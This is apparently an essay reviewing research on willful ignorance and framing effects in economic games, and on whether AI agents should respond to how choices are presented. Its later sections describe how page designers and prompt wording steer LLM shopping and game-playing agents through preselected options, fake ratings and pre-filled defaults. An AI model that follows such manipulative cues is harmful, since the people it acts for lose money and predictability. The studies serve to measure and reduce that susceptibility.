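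Proposers also overestimated how fair responders would find the coin toss. On average, they guessed that 76% of responders would call it fair, while responders guessed 46%. This complicates any theory of norm compliance, because a proposer can sincerely try to do what others find appropriate and still misjudge it in their own favor.

Such a bias can outlast the temptation that produced it. In an experiment by Konow (2000), dictators and recipients stuffed the same number of envelopes, but the dictators were arbitrarily paid at a higher rate. On average, dictators kept 59% of the joint earnings. They then divided the earnings of two strangers who had been paid at the same two rates, with none of their own money at stake. After Konow excluded choices that did not fit the theory, 39% of the dictators still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. People who had not first been dictators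 divided the money equally. Spiekermann concedes that the dictators may simply have identified with the stranger who resembled them.

### Protecting a self-image

*Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models a person who wants to think well of themselves and judges their own character by their actions, to explain why someone would decline free information.

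An example with invented numbers shows how ignorance helps. Suppose that out of 100 people, 50 always look and choose fairly. Another 30 would choose fairly if they knew interests conflicted, but would rather not find out. The remaining 20 would take the $6 regardless, and do not look either. Of the 50 people who do not look, 30 would have been fair if they had known, so each can correctly tell themselves that there is a 60% chance they are one of those 30. Someone who looks, sees that the recipient will lose $4 and takes the $6 anyway can only be one of the 20.

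Ignorance works as an excuse even when the person knowingly chose it. Choosing ignorance is a weaker sign of selfishness than making an informed selfish choice, but people who always look at the information appear less selfish still.

If this is why people avoid the information, some should be willing to pay to avoid it, and they should mind it less after choosing. *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas*, the working-paper version, reports two experiments that found both. Many people looked up the other person's payoff after choosing but not before, and some paid to stay ignorant, which they would not have done if they had merely overlooked the button. Grossman and Hua add that people who are kept ignorant by default readily choose to get the information when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice.

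Vu and colleagues also consider their meta-analysis consistent with the self-image account. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were simply told. The account predicts such a gap, because generous people have nothing to fear from the information. But the gap is weak evidence about motives, because it would also appear if selfish people skipped the information because they had no use for it.

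### Overlooking the button

Some people may stay ignorant because they are not paying attention. If so, they should stay ignorant just as often when they have no selfish choice to excuse. Exley and Kessler (2023) tested this in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*. They kept the payoff tables and screens the same, but for some participants they sent the dictator's payment to a stranger. These participants were dividing money between two other people, so they could not protect a flattering self-image by staying ignorant.

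Across six studies, 62% to 73% of participants avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 41% to 56% did so when it was not. By this comparison, concern for one's image accounts for 14% to 34% of the avoidance.

Earlier researchers often compared the share of people who avoid information with the share who choose selfishly when informed. In Exley and Kessler's data, that comparison would attribute 40% to 56% of the avoidance to image concerns. The comparison is flawed because it counts a fair-minded person who misses the button that reveals the information as someone looking for an excuse.

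People might also pay less attention when they have no money at stake, which would make the estimate for image too low. Exley and Kessler therefore added a version in which both payments went to the person choosing. In that version, 55% did not look at the hidden amount. In the same study, 56% did not look when both payments went to strangers, and 65% did not look in the usual game.

When people had to choose explicitly whether to look, avoidance fell from 65% to 21%. This may be because an explicit refusal is a poor excuse, but avoidance also fell by about half when fairness cost the chooser nothing, and when the money went to two strangers. Much of it therefore seems to come from laziness, confusion or inattention. Participants did care about the results, since 97% chose the option that paid both people more when they could see that it did.

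These results are consistent with the finding that some people pay for ignorance, but they suggest that such people are a minority of those who do not look. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) looked for that minority by following 878 online participants through several kinds of decision. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 23% stayed ignorant of the charity's payment. When they had to weigh fairness between two charities against a larger total, 20% stayed ignorant. When one option was better for a charity and cost nobody anything, 13% did.

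People who ignored the information only when their own money was at stake made 41% of the ignorant choices in the first of these decisions. Another 33% came from people who ignored it in all three decisions, which looks like inattention. A further 19% came from people who looked only when there was no trade-off to make. They may dislike making trade-offs, and staying ignorant lets them simply choose the option with the higher visible payment. A participant in Larson and Capra's experiment gave a similar reason for leaving the payoffs hidden: "the decision will then be easier".

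The 41% still includes people who would have chosen selfishly anyway. Only about half of the 41% chose generously when informed and selfishly when they could stay ignorant, as someone using ignorance as an excuse would. This stricter count gives 21% of the ignorant choices, which is within Exley and Kessler's range, but the agreement is loose because their own method would give only 9% in these data. The participants were less likely to stay ignorant than people in most earlier studies, and the less generous ones were more likely to drop out.

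tho Pesch and colleagues also object to an inference by Vu and colleagues, who concluded that selfishness is the main driver because people who stay ignorant tend to choose the selfish option. Anyone who has not looked has good reason to choose that option, whether they were hiding from the facts or just missed the button.

### Obeying a norm that asks less

People who stay ignorant may also be following a norm as they understand it. Spiekermann and Weiss argue that many norms are coarse, giving clear guidance about known harm but little about a 50% chance of harm. A dictator may sincerely believe that one must not take $4 from someone to gain $1, but that this rule does not apply when the effect is unknown. Moral wiggle room then comes from a gap in the norm and does not require self-deception.

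People who think the norm depends on their beliefs rather than the facts should accept only information that they expect to reduce their obligations. Spiekermann and Weiss found this selective search in a dictator game where dictators could find out how deserving the recipient was. Inattention does not predict this pattern, since an inattentive person would miss both welcome and unwelcome news.

Concern for self-image also predicts this behavior, and these two accounts are much harder to tell apart. Both imply that people will look when they have nothing to lose, and both can explain why some pay not to look. Exley and Kessler cite evidence that observers judge a selfish act more harshly when the person knew its effects. That may be because the norm is less demanding for people who don't know the effects, or because ignorance makes it harder to infer that a person is selfish. Grossman and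 Hua list studies in which information about what others do or approve of reduced ignorance. A sincere follower of norms would respond to such information, but so would someone whose ignorance no longer served as an excuse.

*What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the confusion to the original paper, which treats having an excuse and facing a weaker norm as the same thing. It proposes measuring three mechanisms separately: expected damage to one's social image, the perceived norm and anticipated guilt. The accounts differ most clearly in how people judge their own failure to look. On the self-image account, they hold it against themselves a little, whereas on Spiekermann and Weiss's account, a person who sincerely holds the narrow norm has done nothing wrong by its standard. Asking dictators beforehand whether someone in their position ought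 to look would therefore be more informative than counting how many click to look.

Even a sincere reading of the norm can be mistaken. Spiekermann holds that people have a duty to find things out when doing so is easy and would probably lead to a better act, and a free click is very easy. If that duty is part of the norm, a dictator who does not look has broken the norm before choosing between A and B.

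### Ignorance that serves generosity

Grossman and Hua cite experiments by Moradi and by Kandul and Ritov in which some participants avoided information about payoffs to help themselves act generously. People who expect to be tempted by knowing how much they would give up can choose the generous option without finding out. This behavior is rare, and it often disappears when the wording or the incentives change slightly.

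tho Pesch and colleagues found another group that does not fit the selfish pattern. Of the people who stayed ignorant at least once, 16% did so only when choosing between two charities. They scored higher on measures of concern for others than people who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake. They may have wanted to leave a hard choice between fairness and a larger total to chance. What separates these people from the dictator who avoids seeing the recipient's payoff is the fact they avoid. For that dictator, it is a reason to give up money, while for someone who avoids seeing the price of generosity, it is a temptation to keep it.

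## The case for copying sensitivity to context

People judge taking $3 from a stranger more harshly than keeping back $3, even when both people end up with the same amounts. Whoever designs an agent can build that distinction in or leave it out. The argument for building it in has four premises:

1. Some changes in how a choice is presented mark real differences in the reasons for and against an act.
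2. People rely on one another to respect those differences.
3. An agent that acts for people, or among them, should honor that reliance.
4. A reward that depends only on payoffs cannot teach an agent to do so.

### When a new description is a new choice

Economists and psychologists usually treat framing sensitivity as a mistake because it violates the principle of invariance. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman define this principle as the requirement that different representations of the same choice problem lead to the same preference. They consider it so basic that theorists assume it without listing it as an axiom.

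People often choose differently when the same facts are described differently. In a study of lung cancer treatments, some respondents read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and the period just after it, and 34 are alive after five years. Others read that 10 die during the operation or just after it, and 66 are dead after five years. With radiation, no patients die during treatment, but only 22 of 100 are alive after five years. Radiation was preferred by 18% of those given survival figures and 44% of those given mortality figures. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients.

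Such reactions can also cost money. When Tversky and Kahneman gave people two choices between gambles, 73% picked a pair that together offered a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, even though another pair offered the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750. Everyone chose the better pair once the researchers had added up the amounts, and nobody would want an agent to copy the mistake that the 73% made.

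But the principle covers two descriptions only if the decision maker "upon reflection, would view" them as describing the same problem. A patient who thinks about 90 survivors and 10 deaths will agree that they are the same, but a dictator who thinks about giving $2 and taking $3 may not. Invariance therefore can't settle whether the giving and taking versions are the same problem, because someone first has to decide which features belong to the problem.

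Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that this is true of consistency in general. Nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a dinner guest can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had been a second apple, the guest would have taken one. Write x for nothing, y for the first apple and z for the second:

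- From {x, y}, the guest chooses x.
- From {x, y, z}, the guest chooses y.

A guest may decline the only apple but take one when there are two. Standard consistency conditions forbid this, because adding an apple that the guest doesn't choose should not make taking the other one better than taking nothing. Yet the guest's choices are easy to understand, since taking the only apple would leave none for anyone else.

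A menu can also carry information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak when the menu also lists frog's legs. The diner may reason that a restaurant serving frog's legs probably has a chef who can cook a steak well.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, extend this point to wording. People rarely choose the words of a description at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new treatments are better than the usual one. Doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones, and otherwise quote the mortality rate. A patient who hears a survival rate should then put the chance that the treatment is better at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. A patient who hears a mortality rate should put it at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. The doctor's choice of rate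 is therefore evidence about the treatment, even though the two rates are logically equivalent.

Sher and McKenzie conclude that two descriptions must lead to the same decision only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. This justifies fewer framing effects than it might seem to. For example, a butcher who labels every packet "75% lean" rather than "25% fat" reveals nothing about any one packet by that choice. Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence that the choice of description leaks information when it concerns a single proportion, such as a survival rate, but they are less sure that leaked information explains choices between gambles.

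People can also draw an inference from someone's words without accepting it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", whose structure makes boys the standard of comparison. They found that readers' inferences were crucial to the effects of such wording, but that readers did not always accept what they inferred. An agent could likewise treat wording as evidence about the speaker without adopting the speaker's view.

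Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, makes the bolder claim that a framing effect can be rational even in someone who knows that both descriptions fit the same outcome. His example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter or abandon his fleet. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks such preferences can be rational because a complicated situation contains several reasons, and each description draws attention to some of them.

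Lau replies in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that these preferences carry an unspoken "other things being equal". Someone who prefers coffee to tea can still choose tea over a watery, overpriced coffee. Agamemnon can likewise hold both of his general preferences and then weigh everything once, however his options are described.

Lau gives the better account of choosing. Agamemnon either kills his daughter or doesn't, and the preferences Bermúdez describes do not determine which he should do. But Bermúdez is right about deliberation, since someone who considers an act under only one description may miss a reason against it. An agent could consider an act under several descriptions before choosing, as long as its choice does not depend on which came last. Bermúdez also observes that people usually give up the inconsistent choices produced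 by classic framing effects when they see both versions together. Agamemnon's conflict remains when he considers both descriptions, because it is about what the act does.

### Telling real differences from verbal ones

The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for deciding when two outcomes are really different. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) explains it with Broome's example. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, a basic requirement of rational choice.

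Maurice's preferences are no longer circular if staying at home is counted as two outcomes. He ranks staying at home without being a coward first, then Rome, then the mountains, and staying at home as a coward last.

But if we treat the same option as a different outcome whenever the alternatives change, any set of choices counts as consistent, and consistency no longer rules anything out. Filipović imagines Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat because of passing feelings about each pairing. Herb's choices are consistent if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are separate outcomes.

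Broome answers that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, at least if staying at home really would be cowardly, but the name of the rival stock is not one for someone who wants only returns.

Filipović objects that the rule doesn't say which differences qualify. Suppose Maurice avoids staying at home because he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real thing. To decide whether feeling silly justifies his preference, one already needs a view about which preferences are reasonable.

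James Dreier's less demanding test is whether Maurice himself cares about the difference. Dreier would ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative is Rome, a choice he could never face. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a chooser whose story is equally sensible but who would fail this test. On Mamou's preferred view, decision theory assumes a description that already contains everything relevant to the chooser, and does not determine whether that description is legitimate.

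That may be enough for a person, who already has concerns of their own, but someone designing an agent still has to decide what the agent should treat as relevant. Broome's rule is more useful because the designer has to look for a justification outside the agent's existing preferences. In a workable version, the designer first states how the two presentations differ, without using the disputed words. The designer then asks whether that difference would give someone affected a claim on the agent, or give the agent evidence about something that matters. If it would do neither, the agent should choose the same way under both presentations.

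Taking differs from not giving, however the choice is worded, because the stranger had $5 before the choice began. The strength of the stranger's claim to that money depends on where it came from. List's mail sorters had earned theirs, so they had a good claim. The claim is weaker if an experimenter put the money in an envelope two minutes earlier. In Capraro and Vanzo's experiment, the recipient had never held the 50 cents, so the word "steal" was the only difference.

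A new name for a game passes the test when both players see it, because the name is then some evidence about what the other player will do, as with the Community Game. The name fails if only the agent sees it or if the other party has no move to make.

An agent should normally choose the same option from a list regardless of its order, unless somebody chose that order for a reason. If a manager lists the most urgent repair first, the agent can learn from the order which repair matters most, but it can't learn this from a list that a program sorted alphabetically. An agent that cannot tell whether the order was deliberate should ask or ignore the order.

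Filipović's objection still has force because people can disagree about what counts as a claim, but they disagree much less about alphabetical order than about unearned money in an envelope. The test settles the easy cases and leaves an argument about ownership, which people can have openly without mentioning frames.

### What people are entitled to expect

A real difference would matter less if nobody depended on it, so the next premise is that people do. This premise needs a narrower idea than ordinary expectation, because what people expect can differ from what they are entitled to. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked may fully expect to lose it, but a thief still has no right to take it. A tenant whose landlord always returns deposits late may have stopped expecting the money on time, but is still entitled to get it on time.

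A legitimate expectation is one that a person is entitled to rely on, for example because of possession, a promise or a shared practice. Wanting something to happen is not enough, and it is fair to hold others to the expectation only if they could have known about it. A colleague who privately assumes that the last parking space is theirs has no complaint when someone else parks there, unless the office has assigned them that space.

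Property is the clearest case. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) note that a rule against touching other people's property lets owners trust that things will stay as they left them. To test how firmly people hold to this rule, they described a rich stranger who offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbor's property, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Each of 360 participants judged ten such requests. For each participant, the stakes were the same in all ten, either a sum between $100 and $1 million or the life of Hank's son. About 60% judged every request they saw unacceptable, which is consistent with a strict rule.

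The others were more flexible. Across the study, participants accepted a request more often when the stranger offered more money and less often when people would demand more compensation for that kind of damage. Levine and colleagues explain this by proposing that people imagine a negotiation. Hank may go ahead if he and the neighbor would have agreed to it, which they probably would if Hank could easily compensate the neighbor out of the money.

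A simple concern for the total benefit predicts much of the same pattern, so these judgments alone don't show whether people are weighing total benefit or imagining an agreement. The two explanations differ on what Hank owes afterward. A person who wants only the largest total has no objection if Hank keeps the whole million, while under an imagined agreement the neighbor would get at least the cost of repainting and perhaps half. Levine and colleagues conclude from their studies as a whole that neither fixed rules nor outcomes can fully account for people's judgments.

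People can expect others to leave their money alone even if others often disappoint them, as many of Krupka and Weber's bully-game dictators did by taking everything. Whether the expectation exists depends on what people think others should do, and the ratings of that are clear and have held up well. The more serious doubt is how widely the ratings apply, since two strangers who will never meet have made no plans around the $5. Reliance matters most where people have made plans based on it, as with wages, deposits and secrets told in confidence.

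Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, deals with confidences. On her account, privacy does not mean keeping information secret. It means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it. To describe a flow of information, one has to say:

- whom the information is about,
- who sends it,
- who receives it,
- what kind of information it is, and
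- on what terms it passes, for instance in confidence or under a legal duty.

A patient who tells a doctor about depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer, even if the two messages are identical. Suppose the doctor tells the employer, who does nothing and forgets it, and the patient never finds out. No one's payoff has changed, but the doctor has still broken a confidence that the patient was entitled to rely on.

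Agents will constantly face situations like this. An assistant that arranges meetings may know from the calendar that its user is seeing an oncologist on Tuesday. It can tell a colleague only that Tuesday is taken, or it can also mention the oncologist, and the meeting moves to Wednesday in both cases.

### When the agent acts on someone's behalf

People might hold an agent to different standards than they hold each other. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with Krupka and Weber's coordination method. In September 2025 they asked a representative British sample of 1,153 people to rate all eleven ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half rated a human dictator, and the rest rated a language model to which the dictator had delegated the decision.

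The equal split had the highest average rating in both groups. But raters gave the model lower scores than the human for eight of the eleven divisions:

| Recipient gets | Change in rating when the model decides |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £8 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| £10 | +0.07 (not significant) |

The rating for an equal split fell almost exactly as much as the rating for giving £4, which complicates Niszczota and Antoniou's interpretation of the results as a shift toward more equitable offers. An agent that weighs acts by their appropriateness responds to differences between ratings, and the difference between these two hardly changed. People seem to want the same division from a model as from a person, but to be less comfortable with a model making the decision at all. If so, they also expect the person to make the decision.

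In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They thought refusing a stingy offer was no more appropriate when a model made it on someone's behalf than when a human made it, but they thought refusing a generous offer was more appropriate when it came from a model. That difference in ratings grew from 0.12 when the responder would get 60% of the money to 0.17 when the responder would get all of it. Raters judged a model's refusals about as appropriate as a human's.

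Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a model being too generous with the money of the person it represents. An agent therefore has obligations to both that person and the recipient, and training it simply to be generous would fail the person it represents. Their samples come from two rich Western countries, and they measured judgments about small sums, so the numbers should not be used directly in a reward for an agent elsewhere.

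Raters' approval of an action also doesn't show that an agent ought to do it. A better reason for copying sensitivity to context is that people keep their obligations when they delegate a task. A manager who has promised to pay a supplier on Friday still owes the money then after handing the accounts to an agent. If agents could ignore the promises and property rights that bind the people they act for, anyone could escape an obligation by delegating it. The supplier would then have to ask who was handling the accounts before trusting a promise.

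*A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Joel Leibo and co-authors, offers a more general account. They think people mostly decide how to behave by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this one, and completing the pattern from experience. Approval and disapproval from others keep the patterns in place. Appropriate behavior therefore varies with the setting, and they point out that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service agent should not behave alike.

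This explains how an agent could learn such standards from human examples, but it also exposes a weakness in the argument. A community can enforce a cruel norm as reliably as a kind one. In many places, a husband could long expect to control his wife's wages, and others would have supported him. An agent that completed the pattern would have sent him her pay. Norms also outlast their purpose, as when an office still requires paper signatures because its first computer system could not store them.

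The husband's expectation was not legitimate because it rested on a practice that wronged his wife, so it gave him no claim. Nissenbaum includes a similar check in contextual integrity. She starts with a presumption in favor of established norms, then asks how a practice affects people's interests, whether it is just and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Levine and colleagues' imagined negotiation is another check, since the wife would hardly have agreed to the practice. This check is less reliable when one side is weak enough to agree to almost anything.

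Both checks take judgment, and it is not obvious that the agent should exercise it alone. An agent that drops any norm it considers obsolete is as hard to rely on as one that has no norms. In a 2025 paper that likens society to a patchwork quilt, Leibo and co-authors leave more of this judgment to people. They want communities to be able to adapt agents to their own standards, keep revising those standards and divide authority over them among several bodies. That helps with the paper signatures, but it helps less when the community itself is the problem, as the wife's neighbors might have been. The agent can at least decline to make the transfer and say so, without redistributing the household's money on its own authority.

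### Putting the context into the outcome

The remaining premise, that an agent cannot learn any of this from a reward that depends only on payoffs, is true if taken literally. Such a reward scores giving $2 and taking $3 the same, as Fehr and Schmidt's function does, so training on it gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

A reward computed only from payoffs would be the same for a selfish choice and for a lie that brought about the same result, but people treat the two differently. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy in which one player knew which of two options would pay a second player more. The first player sent the second a message about this, and the second then chose an option. Many senders told the truth although a lie would have earned them more. When people faced the same two pairs of payoffs with no message to send, they chose differently.

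An economist can reply by repeating Broome's move and putting the missing facts into the outcome. Instead of "$8 and $2", the designer can write "$8 and $2, after taking $3 that the stranger had earned". The reward again depends only on outcomes, and it now distinguishes between the two acts.

The reply succeeds logically, but it gives up most of what made rewards over payoffs attractive. In the $10 game there are eleven divisions to value. If the designer adds five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the recipient earned the money, whether anyone made a promise and whether the recipient will learn of the choice, each division comes in 2⁵ = 32 versions, which makes 352 outcomes. Somebody has to establish the facts in each case and decide how much each counts, alone and in combination, which is the same work as finding the appropriateness rating, N(a).

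Herb's problem also arises here. When outcomes include only payoffs, an observer can see that an agent is inconsistent if it chooses $8 under one wording and $5 under another. But once the designer may add any fact to the outcome, some description will always make both choices right.

Filipović suggests accepting that requirements such as transitivity hold only within particular domains, rather than splitting outcomes more finely. A designer could use part of each approach. For one kind of task, such as settling refunds, the designer lists the facts that may change the agent's choice, perhaps who paid, what the shop promised and when the customer complained. The agent must then choose the same way whenever those facts stay the same. The designer has to write the list before anyone looks at the agent's behavior, for the same reason that Krupka and Weber collected their ratings and their choices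 from different people.

A short list of facts will sometimes leave out one that matters, such as that a customer complained late because the shop had given out the wrong address. Making the list longer makes it harder to check and gives the customer more to argue about. Designers can add facts as such cases come up, but until they do, the agent will treat that customer like anyone else who missed the deadline.

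## The case against agents that relabeling can steer

Suppose a shop's agent reads refund requests written by customers, and it pays out more often when they call a parcel "lost" than when they call it "two weeks late", even if the tracking record is the same. Customers will soon learn to write "lost", and those who keep writing "late" will get less money for the same parcel.

People who describe a choice to an agent often have a stake in the result, and they can pick the words. If the agent is sensitive to framing, they can partly control what it does without giving it a better reason to do it. Because companies run many copies of the same model, wording that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

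### Who picks the words

An agent that shops, books travel or fills in forms mostly reads pages that someone else wrote, often to influence people. Designers of such pages use nudges, changes in presentation such as a pre-ticked box that steer a choice without removing any option or changing the prices much. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use "mecha-nudging" to mean subtle changes that influence AI agents without making the page much worse for people. A person checking such a page might therefore see nothing wrong with it.

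*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) points out that a developer who writes the sentence around a suggested value sets how strongly it nudges the model, often without realizing it. Other people deliberately write text to make a model misbehave, and a model whose choices depend heavily on wording gives them more ways to do so. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) argues that people who delegate tasks must be able to predict what an agent will do. They can't if a stranger's page layout decides it, whether or not the stranger meant harm.

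### How strongly presentation moves language models

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online supermarket to buy food for a meal with friends. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each chose between two products in each of six categories. Some saw a neutral page. Others found one product in each pair already selected, or saw a label saying it had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each product was the favored one for half of the agents, so without any influence they would choose the favored product about 50% of the time.

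| Page | Favored product chosen, reasoning off | Favored product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| "Highest satisfaction" label | 96% | 98% |

The agents' own preferences did little to stop them from following the nudges. Half were nudged toward one set of products and half toward the other. Compliance averaged 92%, so even if the first half always complied, the second half did so at least 84% of the time. However, the request specified no preferences or budget, so the agents had little to weigh against a nudge.

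Halimeh and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning changes which nudges work on agents but does not make them robust. The change could also be partly reasonable, because a true satisfaction rating is evidence that a product is good, while preselection is much weaker evidence. A careful shopper would pay more attention to ratings and less to preselection, and one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, went from following the preselected option 84% of the time to 48% when it reasoned more. But the researchers had assigned the ratings arbitrarily, as a dishonest shop could, and the agents took them at face value.

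Whether following a nudge does harm depends on who set it. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) gave people and eight older models a game in which they picked one of several baskets of hidden prizes and could spend points to look at some of the contents. One version offered the basket with the most prizes as a default. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the nudge and 88% with it, while GPT-4o and two other models took it almost every time. This did the models no harm, and GPT-4o Mini's average score rose from 143 points without the default to 180 with it, slightly more than people earned.

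In another version, the game opened by recommending a randomly chosen basket. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. GPT-4o matched people at 171 points without a suggestion but earned at most 159 with one, while people still earned 172.

### One sentence around a number

The clearest evidence that trivial wording matters comes from the October 2026 study by Montero-Porras and colleagues. In one of its two games, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If the group takes X tokens in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X to the player who took it, or nothing if the total exceeds 92. The group does best if everyone takes about 11.5 tokens, which earns each player about 13.2. A player who cares only about their own earnings, and expects the same of the others, takes about 18.4.

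The researchers told seven models that their choice "this round" was already filled in, and added one of four sentences. 26 is a useful test value because no strategy would lead a player to choose it, and four players who all took 26 would destroy the resource. The table shows how likely four of the models were to answer 26.

| Sentence after the pre-filled 26 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.1 | Llama 3.3 |
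|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want" | 27% | 27% | 98% | 1% |
| "has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another" | 88% | 90% | 92% | 0% |
| "is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer" | 50% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number" | 38% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Nothing in the first two sentences explains why GPT-5.4 should go from 27% to 88%, though some deference to "the system suggests" could be defended, since a system may have information the player lacks. Llama 3.3 appears unaffected here, but when the pre-filled value was 18, it answered 18 almost every time under three of the sentences and never under the one saying it could select whatever number it preferred.

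In the other game, players could contribute to a joint fund that paid out only if contributions reached a threshold. The default had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, while Llama 3.3 followed it closely. The sentence about selecting any number weakened the default's average effect in both games, but the ranking of the other sentences differed between the games. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that testing a single wording is not enough to call a model robust or suggestible.

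They tested no Claude or Gemini models because they needed the probabilities behind each answer. They also turned off the models' reasoning. Reasoning might weaken these defaults, as it did for Gemini 3.5 Flash in the supermarket.

### Adding payoffs and removing the story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. A language model wrote the scenarios from a catalog of AI risks, giving each the structure of one of six standard two-player games. In one, a defense minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Each model played both sides, and the models reached the result with the largest total payoff in 61% of cases.

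The stories describe each side's payoffs in words. When the researchers also gave the payoffs as numbers, the models became more self-interested. In prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken, where disaster follows if neither side gives way, the share of welfare-maximizing choices fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the 14 models tested both ways. Play at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching alone, rose by 7.7 points. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, since overall scores typically varied by only 1.6 points when Cobben and colleagues repeated the original runs.

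The models varied widely around the average. The GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models lost 15 to 30 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast gained. A small change is not always a good sign. Gemini 3 Pro had maximized welfare in only 9% of the original prisoner's dilemmas, so it had little room to fall in those games, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet had done so in 75%.

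Cobben and colleagues also removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas. The models then chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, in about 91% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a flaw than it looks, because removing a story can also remove a real reason to cooperate. An arms race, for example, endangers millions of people besides the two ministers whose payoffs are shown. A model that cooperates in the story but defects when it sees only the payoffs may be responding to that difference.

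Adding numbers to a story doesn't remove any such reason, so the 10.6-point drop is more troubling. The models may have treated the scores as a sign that whoever supplied them wanted a high score, much as List's dictators seem to have taken the menu as a sign of what the experimenter expected. That would explain the drop but not justify it, because a minister who writes down the payoffs has not asked anyone to ignore the rival's payoffs.

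In the coordination games, where players win by matching, the models succeeded 85% of the time with payoffs shown. Randomizing the order of the options also lowered that rate by 10.5 points. Choosing the first option works if both players see the same list, but choosing options by their content is safer if the lists may differ. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet seem to have relied more on content, since their success rates fell by only 3 to 6 points.

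### Movement with a reason and without one

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, propose a general measure of how much a model moves. They call two descriptions of a game payoff-equivalent if both offer the same actions and payoffs, apart from the names. Strategic robustness means that a model chooses each action equally often under every such description. For two descriptions, the score is

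R = 1 − D / log 2

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the model's choices are distributed identically and log 2 when they never overlap. So R is 1 for a model that does not move at all and 0 for one that always cooperates under one description and always defects under the other.

Their own figures are only illustrative. They reconstructed them from Lorè and Heydari's charts of rates for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, then shrank the effects by 30%. In the figures without that reduction, GPT-4 cooperated in none of the prisoner's dilemmas set in a business meeting and in 98.7% of those set among friends, which gives an R of about 0.05.

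Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove good judgment, since a model that ignores the game and always defects scores a perfect 1. Nor does a low score prove bad judgment, because the model may be responding to a real difference, one that gives someone a claim or gives the agent evidence. Friendship can be such a difference, since friends have claims on each other that business rivals lack and are more likely to cooperate.

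In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) found both kinds of movement in the same model. They had a language model write many stories around one prisoner's dilemma, varying the topic, the relationship between the players and whether the world was real or imaginary. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral parties 61% and with enemies 44%. This makes sense, because an ally is less likely to exploit a cooperator.

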